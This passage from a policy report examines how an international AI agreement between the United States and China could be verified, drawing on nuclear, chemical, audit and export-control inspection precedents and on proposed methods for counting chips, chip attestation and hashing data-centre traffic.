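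Palmer and Milhollin (2004) raised this objection in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* while the talks were under way, and they also worried about the plant's size. The IAEA had already let the navy screen the centrifuges at a small pilot plant. But some uranium always remains in the pipes and machines, so inspectors can't account for all of it, and the unaccounted amount grows with the size of the plant. For illustration, if inspectors can account for 99.5% of the uranium, 5 kg is unaccounted for at a plant that handles one tonne a year, and 500 kg at one that handles 100 tonnes.

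In September Brazil offered to lower the panels enough to reveal the tubes to and from the centrifuges. On 19 October inspectors saw pipes and valves while the other components stayed covered. They returned in November to check information about the steps remaining before enrichment could begin. On 25 November IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow "credible inspections" and protect commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

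The solution worked because inspectors could check for a hidden uranium supply, which would have to join the pipes, without seeing the centrifuge bearings that Brazil wanted to hide. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first of four planned modules but had to redesign the casings for the later ones. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the rows of centrifuges.

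The inspectors could not learn where the design came from. Palmer and Milhollin suspected that Brazil was hiding technology that came from Urenco, a European enrichment company, while Brazil insisted that the design was entirely its own. The answer mattered for controlling the spread of centrifuges, but the IAEA could account for the uranium without it.

Brazil opened the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*. The IAEA inspects the country's nuclear sites together with ABACC, an agency that Brazil and Argentina created to check each other. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that joint inspections continued in 2024, some of them unannounced, and that the two countries had 80 surveillance cameras between them. The Resende compromise therefore led to a working plant under regular inspection, unlike chemical challenge inspection, though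 its task was easier because uranium in a pipe is not secret.

### Information barriers in the Trilateral Initiative

Screens don't help when inspectors have to measure the secret object itself. The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced this problem in 1996, when they began the Trilateral Initiative. The two states intended to place plutonium from their weapons programmes under IAEA monitoring, including pieces whose shape or composition was still classified. The IAEA had to reach its own conclusions, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required both states to keep weapon design information from the agency.

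Experts from the three parties agreed to check only whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than a certain amount. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) describe the machine they designed for these checks in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*.

1. The host places a closed container in a shielded chamber.
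2. One detector counts neutrons while another records gamma rays.
3. Computers in a sealed cabinet calculate the results and compare them with the agreed limits.
4. The inspector sees a yes or no for the agreed properties and nothing else.

For example, suppose the neutron count indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240. The gamma rays show that there is 0.06 grams of plutonium-240 for every gram of plutonium-239, which is below the agreed limit of 0.1. The object then contains about 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 2.12 kg of the two isotopes together. If the minimum mass is 1 kg, the machine answers yes to all three questions. The inspector never sees the 2.12 kg or the ratio. (The masses are hypothetical, and the parties had not yet set a minimum when Langner and colleagues wrote.)

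The machine forms an information barrier, and each side has a different reason to distrust it. The host fears that it will leak the measurements, so the machine's computers had no hard drives and kept secret data only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone tried to break in during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" would cut the power. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an American demonstration to a Russian delegation in which the system shut down when the hosts tried to breach the barrier.

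The inspector fears that the host has rigged the machine to give a yes result. Normally an inspector would test a detector on a similar object with known contents, but here every similar object was classified. The designers therefore gave the machine an open mode in which the inspector could test unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The measuring equipment received no signal showing which mode it was in, so a machine that gave correct answers in open mode should also give them in secret mode. The experts also discussed testing the machine with artificial detector signals from an electronic simulator, so that an inspector would not have to rely on the host's plutonium. Seals would reveal whether anyone had opened the cabinets between visits.

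Two prototypes had intermittent faults in secret mode that did not occur in open mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secret mode gave them no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues considered letting only the host read the error codes, but the inspector would then have to accept the host's explanation of why the machine had failed.

A yes also would not have shown that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any lump of weapons plutonium above the minimum mass would have passed. That was acceptable for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to keep plutonium out of new weapons. After the measurement, inspectors would have sealed and monitored the container, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. A treaty that counted dismantled warheads would have needed a stricter test.

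The parties discussed using the system at storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States, but never did. Shea wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that neither state had yet made a legal commitment. The initiative ended the next year as political priorities changed in both countries, before anyone could find out whether inspectors would trust the system at a working site. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but by then there was no agreement for it to verify.

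### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier has to protect secrets because the machine collects them. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a way to avoid collecting them. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector would be shown only that a warhead matches one already known to be genuine.

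Their first design used counters that run from 0 to 7 and then start again at 0. Suppose the host secretly sets two counters to 5. The genuine warhead adds 4 to the first, which passes 7 and stops at 1. If the second warhead is identical, its counter also stops at 1, but a fake that added 6 would stop at 3. The inspector can see whether the counters match but, without knowing the starting number, cannot work out that the genuine warhead added 4.

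The three published a later version, which suits simpler detectors, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes a shadow picture on detectors behind it. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would make. If the warhead is genuine, the negative and the new picture add up to the same total on every detector, as in this hypothetical case with three detectors.

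| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host's secret preload | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added by a fake | 300 | 850 | 500 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,000** | **1,150** | **1,000** |

The inspector knew before the test that a genuine warhead would produce a count of 1,000 everywhere, so seeing that result reveals nothing about the design. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, which is 32 here. The fake's excess of 150 is far too large to be chance. If every count were ten times smaller, the excess would be 15 and the typical variation 10, and the inspector could not be sure. Collecting more counts therefore makes fakes easier to detect but takes longer.

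A dishonest host could load the second detector with 150 instead of 300, so that a fake warhead also produced a total of 1,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two preloaded sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use for the known warhead and which for the warhead under test. If one set is dishonest, there is a 50% chance that the inspector pairs it with the genuine warhead. The fake then shows 1,150 and the genuine warhead 850. Over five rounds with fresh sets, a cheating host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection every time. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because the mismatched totals contain information about the warheads.

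Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with blocks of steel and aluminium. Their detectors contained tiny liquid drops that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to rig. Each of the seven detectors was meant to end with about 1,200 bubbles, and a matching set of blocks produced about the same count in each. They clearly detected fakes made by reversing the pattern, adding a steel block or removing one. Replacing one steel block with aluminium was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time, and Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases.

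They also calculated that in a larger inspection of ten items, one of them the known warhead, a host who cheats in the best available way would escape a single round 19% of the time, assuming that the test misses one mismatch in ten. The experiment used no nuclear material, and the blocks faced the beam from only one direction, so the results show that the method works in principle but not how well it would detect a carefully made fake warhead.

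The method also requires inspectors to trust that the known warhead is real. If it is a fake, identical fakes will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls this an open question that depends on classified knowledge of how a state handles its warheads. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes one proposed solution, in which inspectors visit a missile base unannounced and pick a warhead at random with their hosts. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on for deterrence, but it would have to let foreigners choose one of its working weapons.

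Researchers have also tried to make the detectors easier to trust. In Philippe and d'Errico (2020), *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes a gel containing randomly scattered drops and microscopic beads, privately records how it scatters laser light, then brings it to the site. The host cannot duplicate the gel, and a neutron that turns a drop into a bubble permanently changes the scattering. The host can take apart randomly chosen sensors to check that they contain nothing else. The sensor only detects whether bomb material is present and does not compare warheads.

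No arms treaty has used these methods yet. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described the best procedure as still not fully worked out.

### What inspectors could weigh at a data centre

The nearest equivalent to weighing uranium is accounting for chip time. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator would have to assign every hour to a declared training run, serving users, other work, or idle time and repairs. Inspectors could use power meters on the site's supply lines to check roughly whether the chips were busy, without seeing a model or a customer's data.

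As at Resende, small gaps matter more at large sites. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of the chip time at a site with 10,000 chips, the missing share is equivalent to 500 chips. If each chip again runs at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, those 500 chips would need almost 16 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. At a site with a million chips, the missing 5% could complete it in about 58 days. An agreement should therefore limit the unaccounted computation at each site, and across all sites, as an absolute amount, not a percentage.

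But a balanced account of chip time is weaker evidence than a balanced account of uranium. An operator can hide a training run by recording its hours as customer service, but cannot hide uranium by turning it into something else. The records of chips, power and total hours would all be correct, so inspectors would need evidence about the work the chips did to expose the false label.

Checking what leaves the site would be even less effective. A developer can copy a finished model and keep the original, whereas enriched uranium that leaves a plant is gone from it. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts people leaving a site from searches, so under its rules someone could carry the drive out.

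Resende is a better precedent for finding hidden inputs, because a secret uranium supply there would have needed a pipe. A secret group of chips would need power, cooling and cables, which inspectors could trace through a data centre while covers hid the equipment in the racks. Inspectors would still need to count the chips, so the parties would have to decide which labels or parts to leave visible. This method would find extra chips inside a declared building but would not find an undeclared building elsewhere.

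Managed access also depends on inspectors who can recognise when a restriction hides something relevant. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate might struggle to keep its experts, and a developer would reasonably worry that an inspector might leave to join a competitor.

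Computer files are simpler to compare than warheads in one respect. Exact copies of a model produce the same hash, a short code computed from the file. An examiner could compare the hash of the model that passed a safety test with the hash of the one in use, without using random noise or seeing the model's contents. Even the smallest change to the model would produce a different hash, so the operator would have to declare every update.

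Trusting the machine that calculates the hash is harder. The warhead researchers could use drops in a gel instead of electronics because neutrons leave a physical mark. A computation leaves no mark that identifies it, so the evidence has to pass through electronics that one side could have altered. Philippe and d'Errico warn that even complete access to a device's hardware cannot rule out a hidden malicious function.

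## What inspections have the United States and China already allowed each other?

American and Soviet negotiators and the UN's inspectorates worked out most of the procedures for entering secret sites. The United States and China have much less practice with each other, but China has accepted American checks on a ship's cargo, on the auditors of companies that sell shares in New York, and on the use of imported American technology. It has objected to the tracking functions that Congress may soon require in AI chips. Washington made the demands in every case, so these cases show more about what China will accept than about what the United States will.

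### A Chinese ship in a Saudi port

In late July 1993, American intelligence agencies reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold", according to a US diplomat's oral history excerpted by van Heijst (2018), and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, insisted on acting. The United States said the cargo included thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas. China angrily denied the charge. American planes and warships tracked the ship around the Persian Gulf while diplomats spent days persuading Gulf states to let it dock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

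No treaty gave the United States the right to search the ship, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. The American, Chinese and Saudi governments therefore had to negotiate terms for this one case. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) reported that the ship would dock at Dammam and Saudi officials would direct the search. In early September, the State Department admitted that a search of the ship's 600 containers had found no evidence of the chemicals.

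These terms were easier for China to accept than a search at home. A third country ran the inspection, American experts could take part but not lead, and the inspectors saw only cargo. China also benefited from the result. Its Foreign Ministry said the search had proved its repeated denials true, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). But China wanted an apology for American "bullying", and the United States would only call the affair "unfortunate". The state shipping line claimed US$12.93 million in damages, according to the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*.

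After the search, some officials in Washington still believed the original claim, and some suggested that the crew had unloaded the chemicals or dumped them overboard. The shipping line's directors called this "absolutely impossible". Di Hua, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, said sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the ship's original loading list but that Chinese customs had prohibited their export, according to the Stanford University News Service. If he was right, American agencies had good information about a plan and mistook it for information about the cargo. His account is second-hand, but the same mistake could easily happen with an order of chips for a suspected data centre.

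In China the *Yinhe* became a standard example of an American accusation that was confident, public and wrong. The failure to find banned weapons in Iraq in 2003 gave Chinese sceptics another example. If the United States accuses China of hiding a training run, Chinese officials can cite these cases to dismiss the claim. An agreement could make accusations more credible by setting a penalty in advance for false ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the OPCW's executive council can consider charging a country that makes an abusive inspection request.

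### Audit papers in Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for more than a decade Chinese authorities obstructed its access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. They invoked state secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022), and insisted on reviewing the auditors' papers before the PCAOB saw them, according to Thomson Reuters. An auditor's file on a state-owned company could contain contracts with the military.

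Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would ban trading in a company if Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. The three-year count began in 2021, when the PCAOB found that China was obstructing its inspections. About 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, risked losing their American listings (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022, *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*).

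China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed and interview anyone involved. The SEC added that the papers would have no redactions, but that the PCAOB had set up "view only" procedures, which let inspectors read material but not take it away. These procedures protect secrets less than the warhead machines described earlier, because the inspectors see everything and remember some of it. The two sides had not published the agreement, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, so outsiders can't check its exact terms.

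The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its word. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and looked at eight audits. Hong Kong was a useful compromise because the Americans could examine a mainland firm's work without setting up on the mainland.

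The PCAOB's inspectors deliberately chose audits of kinds that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. This tested access well, because a host that opens its most sensitive files will probably open the rest. The inspectors also added audits during the inspection as they learned new details, and China could not have prepared for those. Chinese authorities had to deliver documents halfway through and at the end, so the PCAOB would have noticed any stalling before its staff went home. The PCAOB reported that it received everything it asked for on time, and on 15 December it withdrew its finding of obstruction.

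The PCAOB found that it had full access, but its inspectors also identified numerous potential deficiencies in the audits, about as many as it usually finds on a first visit to a country. George Botic, a PCAOB board member, later said that the inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*. He also pointed to a shift towards auditors based outside China, which the agreement does not address. About 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States that year, and most used such auditors. The PCAOB planned to examine this more closely.

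Inspections were still under way in October 2026. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched one in Shanghai during a four-day trip, the first by a head of the board to mainland China. He also met the chairman of China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. The arrangement has survived four years of worsening disputes over technology, and at least some of the work has moved from Hong Kong to the mainland. Its future is less secure, however, because Washington has been examining the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

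### Visits to buyers of American technology

The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS officials sometimes carry out end-use checks, in which they visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is a genuine business and is using the goods as it promised. In China the Ministry of Commerce hosts these checks, so it can decide when they happen and how long they last. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior US Commerce official, said the ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). That may be enough time to find a machine and read its serial number, but it is much too short to work out what a cluster of computers has been used for.

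On 7 October 2022 BIS announced a penalty for delay, which JD Supra describes.

| Time since the request | If the host government has prevented the check |
| --- | --- |
| 60 days | BIS starts putting the company on the Unverified List, which adds restrictions on its American purchases |
| A further 60 days after that listing | BIS starts putting it on the Entity List, which means that suppliers need a licence that they may not get |

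BIS also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day and removed nine, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. One of the 31 was YMTC, a state-owned company and China's largest maker of a common type of memory chip. For organisations already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately and ended on 6 December.

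The policy seems to have produced some visits. In December BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after checking that they were genuine, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. At the same time it added dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, but these additions do not show how many checks had failed, because BIS can list a company for reasons other than a failed check.

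Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that the restrictions under this policy apply no matter who prevented a visit, so a company can lose its suppliers because its government refused one, even if the company wanted it. That is unfair to the company, but it gives companies a reason to press their government for access. It also lets the inspecting state impose a penalty without deciding who was responsible, which was almost impossible to establish for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

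The deadlines would be far too slow for AI. A host that used both 60-day periods could finish four of the 30-day training runs in the earlier example before the harsher penalty started.

### Tracking AI chips

An inspector may be able to check a chip's location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, which uses computers in known places, called landmark servers. A server sends a signal to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in fibre-optic cable travel only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond.

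Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives its reply after 6 milliseconds. The signal travelled for at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply proves less, because the chip might be far away or the network might be congested.

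American lawmakers want location checks on advanced chips because of smuggling. Companies in countries such as Malaysia buy chips legally, relabel them and send them on to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to stop this. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

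China responded within days. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited the American lawmakers' proposals and said that US experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, but this one put Nvidia under pressure to prove that its chips had no backdoor.

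The American proposals have since become less specific. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The committee on China, which supported the bill, said it would require location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing business practices could count as security measures. By December the expected wording called for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A company might therefore be able to comply by keeping good stock records.

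As of 4 December 2026 the act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In November the Trump administration had not endorsed the act or the two other chip bills in the package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The chip industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But at the end of November, before the vote, Nvidia said that firms renting out AI computing outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits.

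### Verification or backdoor?

Nvidia's denial in 2025 and its announcement in 2026 are compatible, because software that a customer knowingly installs is not a hidden function. The distinction is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because in both cases equipment inside a data centre responds to someone outside it, and the owner can't be sure what else it might reveal or do. A location check does not require remote shutdown, but both depend on a chip that accepts messages from outsiders. As with the warhead detectors, opening the designs to inspection would not remove the owner's doubt.

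China's view of location checks depends on their purpose as well as the technology. China has never promised to do without advanced American chips, so it sees a location check as a way to enforce another country's ban. Under Daley's rule on declaring training runs, the same check could confirm each side's chip inventory, and China would get something in return. China might then regard the check as verification, though it would still want to know who built the equipment and who received the results.

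Washington would have the same doubts if the positions were reversed. It has spent years removing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from American telephone networks because it fears Beijing could use it for spying or sabotage. American officials would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese-made device in an American data centre on its maker's assurance alone.

### How the terms compare

| | *Yinhe* | Audits | End-use checks | Chip tracking |
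| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Chinese right to check the United States** | None | Yes, according to China | None under the 2022 policy | None in the US proposals |
| **Place** | A Saudi port | Hong Kong, later also Shanghai | The buyer's premises in China | Remote, wherever the chip is |
| **Who gets the information** | Saudi, Chinese and American officials | The PCAOB, with some papers view-only | US officials | The chip's maker and the US government |
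| **Cost of refusing** | A ship with nowhere to unload | Loss of US stock listings | Loss of US suppliers | Possibly no chips |

China gave more access for audits and end-use checks after the United States set a deadline and threatened Chinese companies with a loss. The timing suggests that the threats helped, but Beijing may have wanted calmer relations anyway, as President Biden and President Xi met in Bali in November 2022. However, the audit agreement was reached in August, before that meeting, and China had begun handing over some documents in April.

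Both threats were also conditional. A Chinese company could keep its listing or its suppliers if the inspectors got in, so Beijing gained something by agreeing. American policy on AI chips increasingly offers no such incentive. Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and Nvidia has stopped selling even the weaker H200 there. China would not lose access to these chips by refusing inspectors, because it could not buy them anyway. Washington could offer to resume sales in return for inspections, but if the bill passes, it would first need a way around the ban.

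The access China gave for financial reasons also covered only a limited kind of secret. Audit papers can embarrass a state-owned company or reveal a contract, but an inventory of AI chips is more sensitive. The audit agreement is therefore good evidence that China will let American officials choose what to inspect and question the people involved, but weaker evidence that it would do so at a military laboratory.

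### Would the United States admit Chinese inspectors?

None of these cases put a Chinese official inside a sensitive American site. The audit agreement comes closest. China's regulator said it rests on a principle of equivalence, under which each side can inspect the relevant firms in the other country, according to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), but the PCAOB's accounts of the agreement describe only American inspections. China would have little use for the right, since American companies hardly ever raise money on mainland exchanges.

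Chemical weapons inspections are partial evidence of American willingness to accept foreign inspection. The United States and China have both signed the treaty behind them, and both admit the OPCW's routine inspectors. The United States also opened military sites to inspectors who monitored the destruction of its chemical stockpile, which ended in 2023. The OPCW recruits inspectors from member states, including China, but they work for the organisation and must keep what they learn confidential, even from their own governments. A member can also reject individual inspectors in advance. Admitting a Chinese citizen on an OPCW team would therefore be a much smaller concession than admitting a team sent by Beijing.

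The United States can go further, as it did under the INF Treaty when it accepted Soviet inspectors in Utah in exchange for sending its own to Votkinsk. China has not yet obtained a similar bargain, and the 2026 dialogue does not offer one. Small reciprocal visits, perhaps to one commercial data centre in each country, would test American willingness to accept inspection. Washington would also have to decide which parts of an American site to cover, and accept that Chinese hosts would cover the same parts of theirs.

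## Can AI computing be checked when neither side trusts the other's equipment?

Evidence of what AI chips are computing comes through electronics that a rival may have designed, built or altered. Researchers have proposed four main ways to deal with this.

| Method | What the inspecting state has to trust | What it learns | What could leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
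| Counting chips | Its own inspectors and suppliers' records | The most that known sites could compute | Locations and capacity | Usable now |
| Signed records from chips | The companies that designed and made the chips | Which software ran and how much it computed | Little, if the chips are sound | Simple versions are common, but not secure enough between rivals |
| Recording traffic and repeating samples | Its own computers, plus simple parts that both sides can examine | Whether sampled work matches what the operator declared | Little more than a pass or fail, if the isolation works | A design with a few tested parts |
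| Chips that cannot practically train models | Checks on chip production | That new chips add little capacity for training | Chip designs | A proposal |

### Counting chips

Each state would list its AI chips by type, serial number and address so that its declared count could be checked. The other side would compare the list with suppliers' sales records, then send inspectors to the sites.

AI chips leave an unusually good paper trail. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, points out in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips are expensive business equipment, so companies report them to the tax authorities to claim the savings. But a government that wanted to hide chips could also falsify its own tax files. Foreign suppliers' records would be better evidence in that case, though they would not cover chips from the government's own factories.

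Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips at a site. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 chips then needs 150 megawatts, which takes a large grid connection and a cooling plant that satellites can photograph. If a site that declared 50,000 chips regularly draws 150 megawatts, inspectors have a reason to look for more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust evidence. They place more weight on sensors inside the site, such as power meters, which would let inspectors estimate total computation and compare it with the operator's declaration.

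Some chips will always be outside the large sites. Rodriguez and Cox, who outline a proposed US–China deal called Plan A, estimate that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare. If the world had, hypothetically, 20 million AI chips, the other 1% would be 200,000. Fithian thinks OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its GPT-6 Astra model. In principle, then, the remaining 200,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, but they would belong to many different owners, and a cheat would have to bring them together or link them unnoticed.

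According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), states could verify, now or in the near future, how much computing there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and inference. Counting the hardware at each site covers the first two without exposing models or customer data, although the sites' addresses may be sensitive. To learn how a site divides its work, inspectors need evidence from the machines.

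### Signed records from the chips

A chip can produce some of this evidence itself. In attestation, it issues a signed record of what it is or what it has run, usually in these steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is an approved version.
3. As it works, protected circuits record facts such as which program ran and how many operations it used.
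4. An inspector sends a random number. The chip returns a signed record containing that number, which proves that the record is new.

Confidential computing, a related feature, keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It could let an agreed program examine a secret model and release only the result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how chips could report the amount of computation in a job without revealing other details of the job. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method. Some versions are already common because they improve ordinary security.

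Signed records from a chip, known as attestation, can be trusted only if the chip and the company behind it can be. If American inspectors checked Nvidia chips in China, they might trust the design but worry that someone had tampered with the hardware. Chinese inspectors checking the same type of chip in Texas would have a more basic doubt, because the US government might be able to make an American company sign false records. Attestation on American chips could therefore give the United States fairly good evidence about China but give China very little about the United States.

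Even opening a chip may not reveal whether it has been tampered with. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) cites researchers who altered a chip during manufacture without changing its layout. The alteration was nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they failed with all but extremely simple chips. New chip designs would also take years to reach data centres. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build a complex processor that two rival states would both trust.

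### Recording traffic and repeating samples

Cankaya's own design monitors the cables that carry data into and out of a group of chips. A secret computation is of little use until its results leave the machines, so if inspectors can explain all the outgoing data, there is little room for undeclared work. The design can be added to existing data centres and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. It is still a proposal, and Cankaya asked for *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of the design, to emphasise this.

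1. The inspected state divides its chips into isolated groups. For a site that serves a finished model to users, a group might contain a few hundred chips.
2. On each link to the outside, an optical splitter copies the traffic to a network tap. The tap computes a hash, the short code described earlier, for each batch of traffic. It is a simple device that nobody can reprogram, and it does not interpret the contents.
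3. Both states receive the hashes. The inspected state keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of what each batch contains.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the inspected state has to produce the matching data.
5. The data goes into a closed room inside the same data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters, one that each state trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster compares the data with the hashes, then repeats the declared computation.
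6. If the clusters agree, a very short result leaves the room and both states receive identical copies.

Suppose an operator declares that its chips are serving an approved model to users. A real model performs billions of calculations, but this one only multiplies its input by 3 and adds 6. The tap's hash is the remainder after dividing the output by 97. The inspecting state picks a segment of traffic in which the declared input was 1,403, so the model should have produced 4,215. The table shows what happens if the chips sent out 4,215, and if they were doing undeclared work and sent out 4,650.

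| Output the chips sent | Hash from the tap | Output the operator hands over later | Does it match the hash? | Does it match the repeated computation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,215 | 44 | 4,215 | Yes | Yes |
| 4,650 | 91 | 4,650 | Yes | No, the model gives 4,215 |
| 4,650 | 91 | 4,215 | No, its hash is 44 | Yes |

An honest operator passes both tests, but a dishonest one fails at least one of them. If it hands over the true output, the declared model would not have produced it. If it hands over what the declared model would have produced, that output does not match the hash. This toy hash is easy to fool, because 4,312 also gives 44, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second record that fits a good real hash. If the segment passes, the inspecting state learns its number and the result, but sees neither the user's question nor the model.

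If the operator cannot produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the declaration may have been false, but a technical fault is also possible. If the clusters disagree with one another, no result leaves the room. The last two outcomes need investigating, and the parties would have to agree beforehand how to do that.

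### Why neither side needs the other's chips

The inspected state worries that the tap or the inspecting state's cluster will send out secrets along with the results. It receives a copy of everything that leaves them, repeats the calculation on its own equipment and compares its results with the copy. It also passes the signal through its own transmitters, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The inspecting state gets a copy of the retransmitted signal, so it would notice any changes the inspected state made.

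Fast AI chips are too complex for even their owner to trust completely. In Cankaya's design, a small, carefully checked computer gives the fast chip its inputs but not the answer that the operator declared, so a compromised chip cannot simply copy that answer. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the declared one. The only parts that both states have to accept are simple ones without digital logic, mainly the optical splitters, where glass fibres touch. Either side can examine these under a microscope or take them to a laboratory.

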